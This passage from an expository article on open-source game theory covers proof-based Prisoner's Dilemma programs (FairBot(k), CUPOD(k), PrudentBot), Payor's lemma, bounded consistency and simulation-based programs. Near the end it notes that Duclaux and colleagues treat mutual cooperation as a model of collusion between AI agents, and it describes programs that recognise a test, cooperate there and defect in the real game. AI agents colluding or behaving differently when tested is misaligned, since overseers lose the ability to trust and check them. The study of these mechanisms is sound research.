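The same theorem implies that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect when k is large. Let p[k] now be the statement that both copies defect. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find one and defect, so the theorem applies as before. For such large k, each copy gets 1, whereas two copies of FairBot(k) get 2 each.

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates. FairBot(k) defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Despite these defaults, only FairBot(k) cooperates with itself, because searching for a proof of either outcome can make that outcome self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings to each other should first adopt a policy of cooperating when they can confirm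 that the other side will. Otherwise, if they have been cooperating only because neither understood the other well enough to predict a defection, greater openness could end the cooperation.

Two copies of FairBot(k) are also a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program could get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot(k) cooperates, which never happens if the proof system is sound. FairBot(k) is much less fragile than the exact-copy program. Adding a comment to one copy changes its text but not its behaviour, so with a large enough budget both copies still cooperate.

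Programs that use different rules can also cooperate. Critch and colleagues define a program called CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Two copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate with each other when k is large. A few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof of this implication, so for large k, a proof of at most k/2 symbols is short enough to make both copies cooperate, and the bounded theorem applies with f(k) = k/2. The same argument shows that CIMCIC(k) and FairBot(k) cooperate with each other.

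This approach also works when cooperation is not certain. Another variant searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. When q is 0.9, this probability is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

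To handle programs with different budgets, Critch lets the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's code. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about an opponent has to name that opponent. If the opponent's budget is a number that takes ten billion digits to write out, a budget of a billion symbols may be too small even to write down the statement that the opponent cooperates. A program with budget k is G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(L) symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, where L is the length of the opponent's source code and G is a fixed increasing function.

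Suppose G(L) eventually exceeds e(C × L) for every constant C, and that verification takes little enough compute for the bounded theorem to apply. Then any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both budgets are above some threshold, however much they differ. Programmers can write the two programs separately and in different programming languages. If the compute needed for verification grows linearly, G(L) = L² grows fast enough.

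G-fairness requires a program to cooperate when it can verify that its partner will cooperate, but does not require it to defect otherwise. A program that always cooperates is therefore G-fair, although any defector can exploit it. FairBot(k)'s proof search protects it against defectors, and G-fairness describes the partners with which it can still cooperate.

### Finding the proof, or supplying it

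Even a short proof can take too long to find in practice, because the time for an alphabetical search grows exponentially with the proof's length. With the 100 printable characters that Critch and colleagues use, a computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need more than 300 trillion years to check every twenty-character string, and a proof about two programs would be much longer than that. This search time is one reason some researchers prefer programs that run one another.

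The bounded theorem doesn't depend on the alphabetical order, however. If someone finds the proof in advance and the search tries it first, both copies can check it and cooperate within a fraction of a second. The proof can come from an untrusted source, because an invalid one would fail FairBot(k)'s check.

Supplying a proof reduces the compute needed to accept an opponent but not to refuse one. No valid proof exists that a defector will cooperate, so FairBot(k) as defined still tries every string before it defects. A practical version would have to stop after trying the supplied proof and perhaps some likely alternatives. Stopping early would change the argument for cooperation, because step 5 relies on the search finding a proof whenever a short enough one exists. The supplied proof would have to show that the shortened search also succeeds. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that the details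 of the proof will depend on how each program works, and that faster checking leaves less room for the programs to differ.

Critch and colleagues also imagine a human equivalent, a "cooperative affidavit". Two organisations inspect each other's policies, staff and culture, and attach the records to a signed document. The document states that it and the records are enough to predict that both organisations will cooperate. Each has a policy of cooperating once it can confirm that the other will, so each reads the document, accepts the prediction and cooperates. The document is not a contract and adds no penalty for defecting. Most of the work is in adopting the policies and inspecting the records. The document supplies the remaining argument so that neither side has to find it.

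FairBot(k) rewards cooperation that is legible, meaning that a checker can verify it within its budget. If a program cooperates with FairBot(k) but the shortest proof of this has more than k symbols, the program gets 0. If its author simplifies the code until a proof fits, it gets 2. This gain depends on k and on the proof system, so code that is legible to one checker may not be legible to another. FairBot(k) also cooperates with G-fair programs, so authors benefit from writing programs that reward legible cooperation in others.

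Critch and colleagues left open whether these rewards would lead a whole population to favour legible cooperation. Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues address part of that question, using eight programs that include FairBot(k), CUPOD(k), an unconditional cooperator and a defector. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection; when only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator −1. Programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot(k) survived in every one. It was the only survivor in eight runs, and in 955 it shared the population with two other programs, one of them the unconditional cooperator. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which defects only against FairBot(k), the share of fully cooperative runs fell to 97.5 per cent.

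All of these programs are short, so the simulations do not test whether complicated code would die out. The payoffs also ignore the computing time spent searching for proofs. If FairBot(k)'s payoff were reduced for the computing time it used, as in Halpern and Pass's games, unconditional cooperators would do better than FairBot(k) once the defectors were gone. They could then displace it, and defectors could invade again.

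### Payor's lemma

Critch later found a shorter route to this kind of cooperation. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023), he used a lemma by James Payor:

If the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it also proves x.

Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) interprets □x → x as trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma, which has a six-line proof, assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy in this sense.

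1. x → (□x → x). This holds for any statement x, because a conditional is true whenever its conclusion is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1, by distributing provability over implication.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

Critch counts about eighteen lines in a proof of group cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem. A proof that uses Payor's lemma does not need the extra sentence ψ, because the programs' rule for cooperating already has the circular form that the argument requires. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that this proof also avoids inner necessitation.

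A two-player program based on the lemma cooperates if it finds a proof of "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". With no limit on proof length, this rule is equivalent to the usual definition of FairBot, according to *Is there only one FairBot?*. Payor had hoped his approach would go beyond Löb's theorem, but in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) he concedes that its core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". He later added that his constructions still seemed better founded.

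Payor suggests that members of a group can share the work of checking by agreeing on one process that activates only after verifying that its activation will lead everyone to cooperate. Each member then needs to verify only that the process activates. This simplifies the logic, but Payor warns that it also leaves the group open to manipulation if the shared process verifies badly. In his alternative, each member does its own checking, and the argument that the group will cooperate is extended one member at a time.

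The players may also use different proof systems. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of each player's system, so choosing between two systems that both seem sound can "make or break cooperation". Critch's group theorem allows each member to have its own system, as long as they all extend Peano arithmetic. But each member has to verify a statement about what all the systems prove, so it needs to know which systems the others use.

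These results place no limit on proof length. In a comment on Critch's post, Payor sketched a bounded version that looks for increasingly long proofs. Program A has a budget k and a fixed allowance C. For each i up to k, it looks for a proof of at most i symbols that if A's cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols, then B cooperates. A cooperates with B if it finds one.

Suppose B follows the same rule, and suppose A's cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols. A few more symbols turn this into a proof of the conditional B is looking for, whose conclusion is A's cooperation. If B's budget is large enough, B finds this proof and cooperates. This short argument is itself the proof A is looking for, so A cooperates. By the same reasoning, so does B. Payor's comment asserts, without a detailed proof, that two such programs cooperate when both budgets are large enough and defect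 otherwise.

The overhead of verifying proofs matters again when considering whether an opponent could exploit the program. A has found an i-symbol proof that if A's own cooperation can be proved in at most i + C symbols, then B cooperates. This protects A only if a proof of A's cooperation within that limit exists. The obvious way to prove that A cooperates is to verify the i-symbol proof inside the system, which again requires inner necessitation. Even on Critch and colleagues' linear assumption, the length of that verification is a multiple of i, which for long proofs is more than i plus a constant. Payor's version therefore makes cooperation easier to establish, but it still needs a separate argument that C is large enough to keep the program unexploitable.

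### Has anyone run FairBot(k)?

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two copies of FairBot(k) could run on an ordinary retail computer and finish by cooperating with each other. They proposed replacing the alphabetical search with the guided search methods in existing proof software such as HOL and Coq. No one appears to have publicly reported doing this. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues described the search as "computationally impractical" and worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

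A Haskell program can determine how these programs would play if each had unlimited time to search for proofs, and it is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of them. It does not carry out the searches, and its results do not include the search budget each player would need.

Better tools for finding proofs could make the conjecture easier to test. Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues, including proofs that would be laborious to write by hand. However, FairBot(k) could not use those proofs directly, because they show in Lean that a short proof exists in Peano arithmetic, and FairBot(k) needs the text of that short proof. Someone would still have to write it out in the format FairBot(k)'s checker accepts, for the exact pair of programs that will play.

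## Commitments that depend on a search finding nothing

Two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate because each can find a proof that the other's search will succeed. Some programs cooperate only if a search fails. CUPOD(k), for example, cooperates when it finds no proof that its opponent will defect. To rely on such a program, a checker has to establish that the search will find nothing, which can take a much longer proof.

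One string is enough to show that a search succeeds. If a proof of at most k symbols exists, the search will reach it and a checker can verify it. To show that the search fails, the checker has to rule out every string of at most k symbols. Testing them one at a time yields a proof of failure, but its length grows exponentially with k. A shorter proof has to give a general reason why none of the strings works.

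People who trust that the proof system is sound can conclude, without running the search, that FairBot(k) will find no proof that a defector cooperates. A program that acts only on proofs cannot rely on the system's soundness unless the system itself proves it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove even that it is free of contradictions. For any particular number n, however, it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. The outcomes of several games between programs depend on how long the system's proof of this fact has to be.

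### A failed search with no short certificate

A certificate of failure is a proof that a program's search finds nothing and that the program therefore takes its default action. Duclaux and colleagues use a self-defeating program called AntiBot to show that a certificate can need more symbols than the search allowed. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

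Suppose there is a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot(k) defects against itself. AntiBot(k) would find it and cooperate, so the proof would establish a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system. Therefore no such proof exists, the search fails, and AntiBot(k) defects. A certificate would have to prove that AntiBot(k) defects against itself, so it must be longer than k symbols.

FairBot(k) does not have this problem, because finding a proof that two copies cooperate makes them cooperate. For AntiBot(k), finding a proof of defection would make the proof's conclusion false. The argument does not show how much longer than k a certificate has to be. Few people would submit AntiBot(k), but more ordinary programs have the same problem.

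### A program that defects only against CUPOD(k)

CupodTrollBot(k), which Duclaux and colleagues also designed, cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k). It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot(k)'s text differs from CUPOD(k)'s, so no such proof exists when CupodTrollBot(k) plays FairBot(k), and CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates for every value of k. FairBot(k) cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.

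The natural proof has four steps.

1. FairBot(k)'s text differs from CUPOD(k)'s. When k is large, this takes very few symbols compared with k.
2. Suppose CupodTrollBot(k) found a proof that the texts are the same. Joining that proof to step 1 would give a contradiction, with a proof slightly longer than k.
3. No contradiction has a proof that short.
4. The search therefore fails, and CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.

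Only the third step might need a long proof. It is the bounded consistency statement Con(n), which means that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Here n is slightly more than k, and FairBot(k) finds the argument only if all four steps fit within k symbols.

No other proof can avoid the third step, because any proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates leads to a statement of bounded consistency. Any statement follows from a contradiction in a few lines, so if the system had a short proof of a contradiction, it would also have a short proof that FairBot(k) is CUPOD(k). CupodTrollBot(k) would find that proof and defect. Therefore, if FairBot(k) can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, a few more lines prove that no contradiction has a proof of nearly k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that the longer proof has k symbols plus a multiple of (log₂ k)², and that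 it establishes Con(n) for n equal to k minus a multiple of log₂ k. If k is a billion and both multipliers are 1, a proof of about a billion plus 900 symbols would rule out any proof of a contradiction up to about a billion minus 30 symbols long.

If FairBot(k) can find a proof that CupodTrollBot(k) will cooperate, both programs cooperate and, under Howard's payoffs, each owner gets 2. If it cannot, FairBot(k) defects while CupodTrollBot(k) still cooperates, so FairBot(k)'s owner gets 3 and CupodTrollBot(k)'s owner gets 0.

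That owner could avoid this problem by writing a program that compares the opponent's text with CUPOD(k)'s symbol by symbol, as the exact-copy program does, and defects only if they match. The policy is the same, but it no longer depends on a failed search. A proof that the program cooperates with FairBot(k) only has to trace a short comparison, so FairBot(k) finds it when k is large.

### How long a proof of bounded consistency must be

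In 1979, the logician Harvey Friedman proved that for some positive number ε, a system needs at least n^ε symbols to prove its own Con(n), and asked whether a fixed power of n is enough. Pavel Pudlák later showed that it is enough for many systems, including Peano arithmetic. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews both results.

The lower bound comes from a statement that resembles AntiBot's and amounts to "This statement has no proof of n symbols or fewer". A sound system could not prove it in n symbols or fewer, so it is true, and any proof of it must be longer than n symbols. It also follows from a statement of bounded consistency by a fairly short argument. If the system could prove bounded consistency in very few symbols, adding this argument would give too short a proof of the self-referential statement. The less work verification takes inside the system, the higher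 the lower bound.

The upper bound adapts a common way of proving consistency: showing that every provable statement is true and that a contradiction is not. This normally requires a definition of truth for all formulas, which the system cannot express. But a proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and the system can define truth for those. Pudlák shows that the definitions and the steps that use them have a total length bounded by a fixed power of n. The resulting proof is far shorter than one that checks every string, which takes exponentially many cases in n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*.

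| Length of a proof of Con(n) in the same system | What is known |
|---|---|
| Less than n^ε, for some ε > 0 | Impossible |
| About n | Open |
| Some fixed power of n | Possible for Peano arithmetic and many other systems |
| Exponential in n | Always possible for a consistent system, by checking every string |

FairBot(k) needs a proof in the second row, and that proof can be only slightly longer than n, so even an upper bound of 2n would not be enough. Sharper results exist for calculi in which a proof may name an object after showing that one exists. There the lower bound rises to a multiple of n/(log n)², and some theories with finitely many axioms have an upper bound of a fixed multiple of n. If n is a billion and the multiple in the lower bound is 1, the proof needs at least 1.1 million symbols but could still be shorter than a billion. Duclaux and colleagues call the remaining question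 the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer to it.

The question matters because both programs have the same budget. If CupodTrollBot searched proofs of up to k symbols and FairBot's budget were a high enough power of k, Pudlák's upper bound would guarantee a certificate that FairBot could find. A checker can therefore rely on a failed search if its budget is much larger than its opponent's. Two programs cannot both do this with each other, since each would need a larger budget than the other.

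A larger budget may not help enough if the opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system than the checker uses, because the checker then has to prove that the stronger system has no short contradictions, say of up to n symbols. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a system can do this for an extension that adds the axiom of its own consistency, but the only known general method is to check every string. Pudlák conjectures that no method can keep the length of these proofs within a fixed power of n. Proving this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still open. However, Freund and Pakhomov found an extension of Peano arithmetic, stronger than the original, for which Peano arithmetic can rule out such contradictions with proofs whose length is within a fixed power of n.

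*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers how someone might convince a sceptic, who accepts only a weaker system than Peano arithmetic, that looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is a waste of time. If the conjectured lower bounds hold, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so reading a million-symbol proof would give her no assurance about contradictions of a million symbols.

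### PrudentBot

PrudentBot, introduced by Barasz and colleagues, adds a second test to FairBot's so that it can defect against an unconditional cooperator. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and another that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test.

Barasz and colleagues answer the objection that it is unfair to defect against a program that always cooperates. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into something worse but will not, so the two can be described as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody thinks the person should infect friends to repay the virus. Critch and colleagues see a further advantage in large populations, where PrudentBots could drive out unconditional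 cooperators and so leave defectors with fewer programs to exploit.

The second test must involve a third program. FairBot and an unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so proofs about how they act toward PrudentBot cannot distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program's action depends only on proofs about how its opponent acts toward it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

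But the second test can require a proof that a search will fail. FairBot defects against a defector only because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the defector will defect, but it cannot prove that it has no proof of the opposite, because that would require proving its own consistency. In the version with no limit on proof length, PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it ran both tests in Peano arithmetic, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

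Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited compute exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, PrudentBot(k), which has k symbols for each of its two proofs and uses the same proof system for both. Each cell of the table lists PrudentBot's action first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Opponent | No limit on proof length | Limit of k, if certificates do not fit | Limit of k, if they do fit |
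|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| Always defects | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how PrudentBot(k) plays against fourteen programs, including itself, when k is large and both programs in a pairing have the same budget. If certificates do not fit within k symbols, the second test makes PrudentBot(k) defect against all fourteen. If they do fit, it cooperates with four: FairBot(k), itself, CIMCIC(k) and a program called EBot.

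PrudentBot(k) depends on the open question only because every program in this framework uses the same proof system. With a single system, it can only allow longer proofs. As Pudlák points out, a theory that proves a system's consistency outright can prove Con(n) for that system in about log n symbols, by filling in the value of n. A version of PrudentBot(k) that ran its second test in PA+1 could therefore certify FairBot(k)'s failed search well within its budget. Its first test, which protects it from exploitation, could stay in Peano arithmetic. If the opponent's own search used PA+1, however, PrudentBot would need a still stronger system.

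### FairBot(k) against CUPOD(k)

Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot(k) into CUPOD(k), and vice versa. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two programs meet, FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. This would follow if the symmetry forced them to take opposite actions, because FairBot(k) never cooperates with a program that defects. But Critch and colleagues noted that the symmetry may not be exact, because exchanging the two words in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If a proof about cooperation were one symbol longer than the matching proof about defection, only the shorter proof might fit within k symbols.

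Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system in which the exchange is exact. Their system adds to Peano arithmetic two constants for the actions and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1. The axiom does not specify which is which, and the system includes it in both orders.

1. Take any proof and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of arithmetic do not mention them, the added axiom becomes its other version, and the rules of logic apply as before. The result is a valid proof with the same number of symbols.
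2. The exchange must also turn a statement about FairBot(k) into one about CUPOD(k). If a fixed number stood for each program, exchanging the constants would leave that number unchanged. The system therefore builds each program's name from the two constants, so that exchanging them turns one program's name into the other's.
3. FairBot(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) looks for a proof that FairBot(k) defects. The exchange turns either proof into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
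4. If both succeeded, FairBot(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. FairBot(k) would then have found a proof of a false statement, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

When FairBot(k) plays CUPOD(k), FairBot(k) defects and gets 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k, whereas the bounded Löb theorem applies only above some unknown threshold. FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that FairBot(k) defects. Both statements are true, but their proofs are longer than k symbols, so both searches fail. Unlike the programs in the earlier examples of failed searches, these are programs that somebody might want to use.

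The proof depends on the symmetry of this system. In a system that used 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, matching proofs might differ slightly in length, and the third step would need a separate argument.

### An example with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. They intended it to defect only when it would otherwise be exploited. In an exercise marked "easy", they ask how it plays against an unconditional cooperator, and answer that both cooperate. This seems right because an unconditional cooperator never exploits anyone.

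Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID(k) defects against every program when k is large. If DIMCID(k) defects, the statement "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, its opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does, because its premise is false. A short proof that DIMCID(k) defects could therefore be extended in a few lines to a proof of this statement, and finding that proof would make DIMCID(k) defect. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that it does defect. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

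This also settles how FairBot(k) plays against DIMCID(k), which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. For large k, DIMCID(k) defects, so FairBot(k) cannot find a proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, and it defects too.

How CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) play against each other remains an open question. Both programs cooperate if CIMCIC(k) can prove that its own cooperation would imply CUPOD(k)'s. Otherwise, CIMCIC(k) defects, and CUPOD(k) defects only if it can prove that CIMCIC(k) will. Duclaux and colleagues show that either proof, if it fits within k symbols, would also yield a proof of bounded consistency in about k symbols, so these questions are at least as hard as the bounded consistency problem.

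### Checking the outcomes by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of these results in Lean. The development has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean checks every proof. They still have to check that the theorems are about the right things, so the researchers list ten definitions on which every result depends, including the length of a proof, the encoding of a program and what it means for a program to choose an action.

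Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program's game against itself. Lean proofs establish the outcomes of 69. For each of the other nine, the Lean proofs show that the outcome depends on whether a particular proof fits within k symbols. That proof would yield a proof of bounded consistency in about k symbols. All nine involve FairBot(k) or CIMCIC(k), the only two of the twelve programs that need a proof before they cooperate.

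Two of the nine appear in a smaller library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues use to study equilibria. The library contains FairBot(k), CUPOD(k), an unconditional cooperator, a defector, and four programs that run their opponent against simple programs and respond to what the opponent does.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Does whatever its opponent does to an unconditional cooperator |
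| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both an unconditional cooperator and a defector |
| DBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with a defector, and otherwise cooperates |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with a defector; otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with an unconditional cooperator or with a program that mirrors it |

When DBot plays FairBot(k), it determines that FairBot(k) defects against a defector, so it cooperates. FairBot(k) can cooperate in return only if it proves that its own search against the defector would fail. It needs the same kind of proof to cooperate with EBot. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that these proofs do not fit within its search limit, then repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption.

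### Equilibria and evolution in the eight-program library

These games use the payoffs of the evolutionary simulations, in which mutual defection gives 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Players may randomize among the eight programs. If certificates do not fit, the equilibria form three groups. Duclaux and colleagues list 21 extreme equilibria, and every other equilibrium is a mixture of extreme equilibria from the same group.

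| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot(k) with probability at least 1/9. At that minimum, they choose the unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3 and TitForTatBot with probability 2/9. A player who switched to the defector would get 3 from the unconditional cooperator and nothing from the others, for an average of 2. Switching to OBot would also average 2, because it gets 2 from the unconditional cooperator and 3 from TitForTatBot. If the players chose FairBot(k) any less often, one of these switches would become profitable.

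The simulations in which all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation also assumed that certificates do not fit. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, a few populations fell short of full cooperation, and these show how FairBot(k) can decline. One of the added programs, DupocTrollBot(k), defects only against FairBot(k). It cooperates even with defectors, which get 3 from it while FairBot(k) gets 0. Once FairBot(k) is rare among defectors and OBots, it earns a positive payoff only when it meets a copy of itself, so it recovers very slowly. When the researchers also added CIMCIC(k) and its mirror image, every run again reached full cooperation, and both CIMCIC(k) and FairBot(k) survived. DupocTrollBot(k) cooperates with CIMCIC(k) because it does not recognise that program.

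If certificates do fit, FairBot(k) cooperates with DBot and EBot in the eight-program library. It gets 2 from each instead of 3, and they get 2 instead of −1. The three groups of equilibria remain, and two more appear, in which both players cooperate with probability 14/27 and 43/147 respectively. Of 1,000 runs, 959 reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended, a state that FairBot(k) invades only very slowly. The main finding of Duclaux and colleagues, who treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents, therefore holds whether or not certificates fit. Proving that searches fail lets FairBot(k) cooperate with more opponents, but slightly fewer populations end up cooperating.

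## Programs that run one another

Instead of searching for proofs, a program can run its opponent's code and copy what it does. This works even on code that nobody can analyse, as long as a computer can execute it. The simplest such program runs the opponent, with its own source code as the opponent's input, and takes the same action. Oesterheld told Filan that this program works if one player submits it first and the other then chooses a reply, because the second player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both players submit it, however, every run waits for another to finish, which is the endless regress that Howard noticed.

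### Cooperating at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld removed this regress by adding one instruction. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, uses a small positive number ε, such as 0.05.

```
With probability ε:
    cooperate and stop
Otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this one
    and take the same action
```

When both players submit it, each run ends at once with probability ε and otherwise starts one more run. If R is the expected number of runs, counting the first, then

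R = 1 + (1 − ε)R, so R = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, Row's program starts a chain of 20 runs on average, and Column's program starts a separate chain of the same expected length. About one chain in 170 has more than 100 runs, but the probability of an endless chain is zero. The last run in a chain cooperates outright, the run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate for any positive ε.

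Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the outright cooperation in place of the first round. He extends the method to other repeated-game strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, and proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of those strategies.

A program that always defects benefits from the random cooperation. It gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its average is

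3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 it could get by cooperating. A program that cooperates with probability p gets 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε), which lies between the payoffs for always defecting and always cooperating, so it does no better. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore a program equilibrium whenever 0 < ε ≤ 1/2.

| ε | Expected runs in a chain | Payoff to a constant defector | Payoff to the program facing it |
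|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.999 |

A smaller ε reduces the loss to defectors but makes the chain longer. Unlike FairBot(k), the program can always be exploited a little, but a defector gains no extra advantage from tangled code as long as the code halts.

Like FairBot(k), the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, and so gives up the point it could have gained by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a mistake. An opponent might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the first would lose the cooperation of the second. In a real tournament, though, he would expect perhaps 30 per cent of entries not to work, and he would try to exploit those.

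No fixed time limit is long enough for every chain. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if the time runs out. Suppose one second allows 100 runs. When BudgetBot plays the ε-grounded program with ε = 0.05, only every second run can end the chain, so BudgetBot runs out of time in about 8 per cent of games. It then defects even though its opponent would have copied its cooperation.

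A comment on the post proposes giving each program a fixed allotment of computing steps, part of which it can pass to any program it runs. But if programs can see their allotment, one that still has all of it must be playing the real game and can defect safely, like a player in the last round of a repeated game. Random stopping avoids this because a simulated run looks the same as a real one.

The post also describes a much shorter check: running the opponent against an unconditional cooperator. Against the ε-grounded program, this takes only two nested runs. However, an opponent can read the code of the program it faces, so it can recognise the test, cooperate there and defect in the real game. To predict how an opponent will treat it, a checker has to run the opponent against the checker's own code, which creates the chain.

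### More players and longer memories

In a three-player game, a program may need to run both opponents before deciding. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the expected number of runs ten levels down is about 600. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that for ε below 1/2 this process stops with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 per cent here.

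A program can instead run one opponent chosen at random and copy it. In one three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This approach fails when a player needs to know who defected first. In another game, player 1 can punish player 2 only by transferring points from player 2 to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by doing the reverse. If player 1 runs player 2's program and it defects, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

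Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program takes a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as input and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.87, 0.02. Only the fourth number is below 0.05, so the program acts as if three rounds of a repeated game had already taken place. It works out the first round by running every player's program, including its own, on the sequence starting at 0.02, where each program acts immediately. For the second round it starts the sequence at 0.87, and for the third at 0.31. It then chooses its real action in response to all three rounds.

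Every simulated program has fewer previous rounds than the program that started it, so the simulations must eventually end. Removing the beginning of a random sequence leaves another random sequence, so a simulated program still has no evidence that it is in a simulation. These programs can use strategies that depend on the whole history, such as grim trigger, whereas Oesterheld's earlier program responds to a single move.

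If all the programs receive the same random sequence, they simulate the same imaginary game. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. If a way of choosing the actions jointly at random gives each player more, on average, than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player, then some equilibrium of these programs produces exactly those average payoffs.

The players could obtain a shared sequence by combining random strings, as in Fortnow's proof. But a finite string allows only a limited number of rounds. A program that could recognise the last possible round could defect there, since no other program would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this too hard to exploit, and leave the question for future work. Filan worried that players would also have to agree on the source of randomness and on ε. Oesterheld replied that programs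 with somewhat different values of ε still stop, although they no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game.

Without a shared sequence, each program simulates a different game. Row's program might punish a defection that happened only in its own simulation, while everyone cooperates in Column's. A folk theorem still holds if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action. Howard's payoffs have this form, since a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting.

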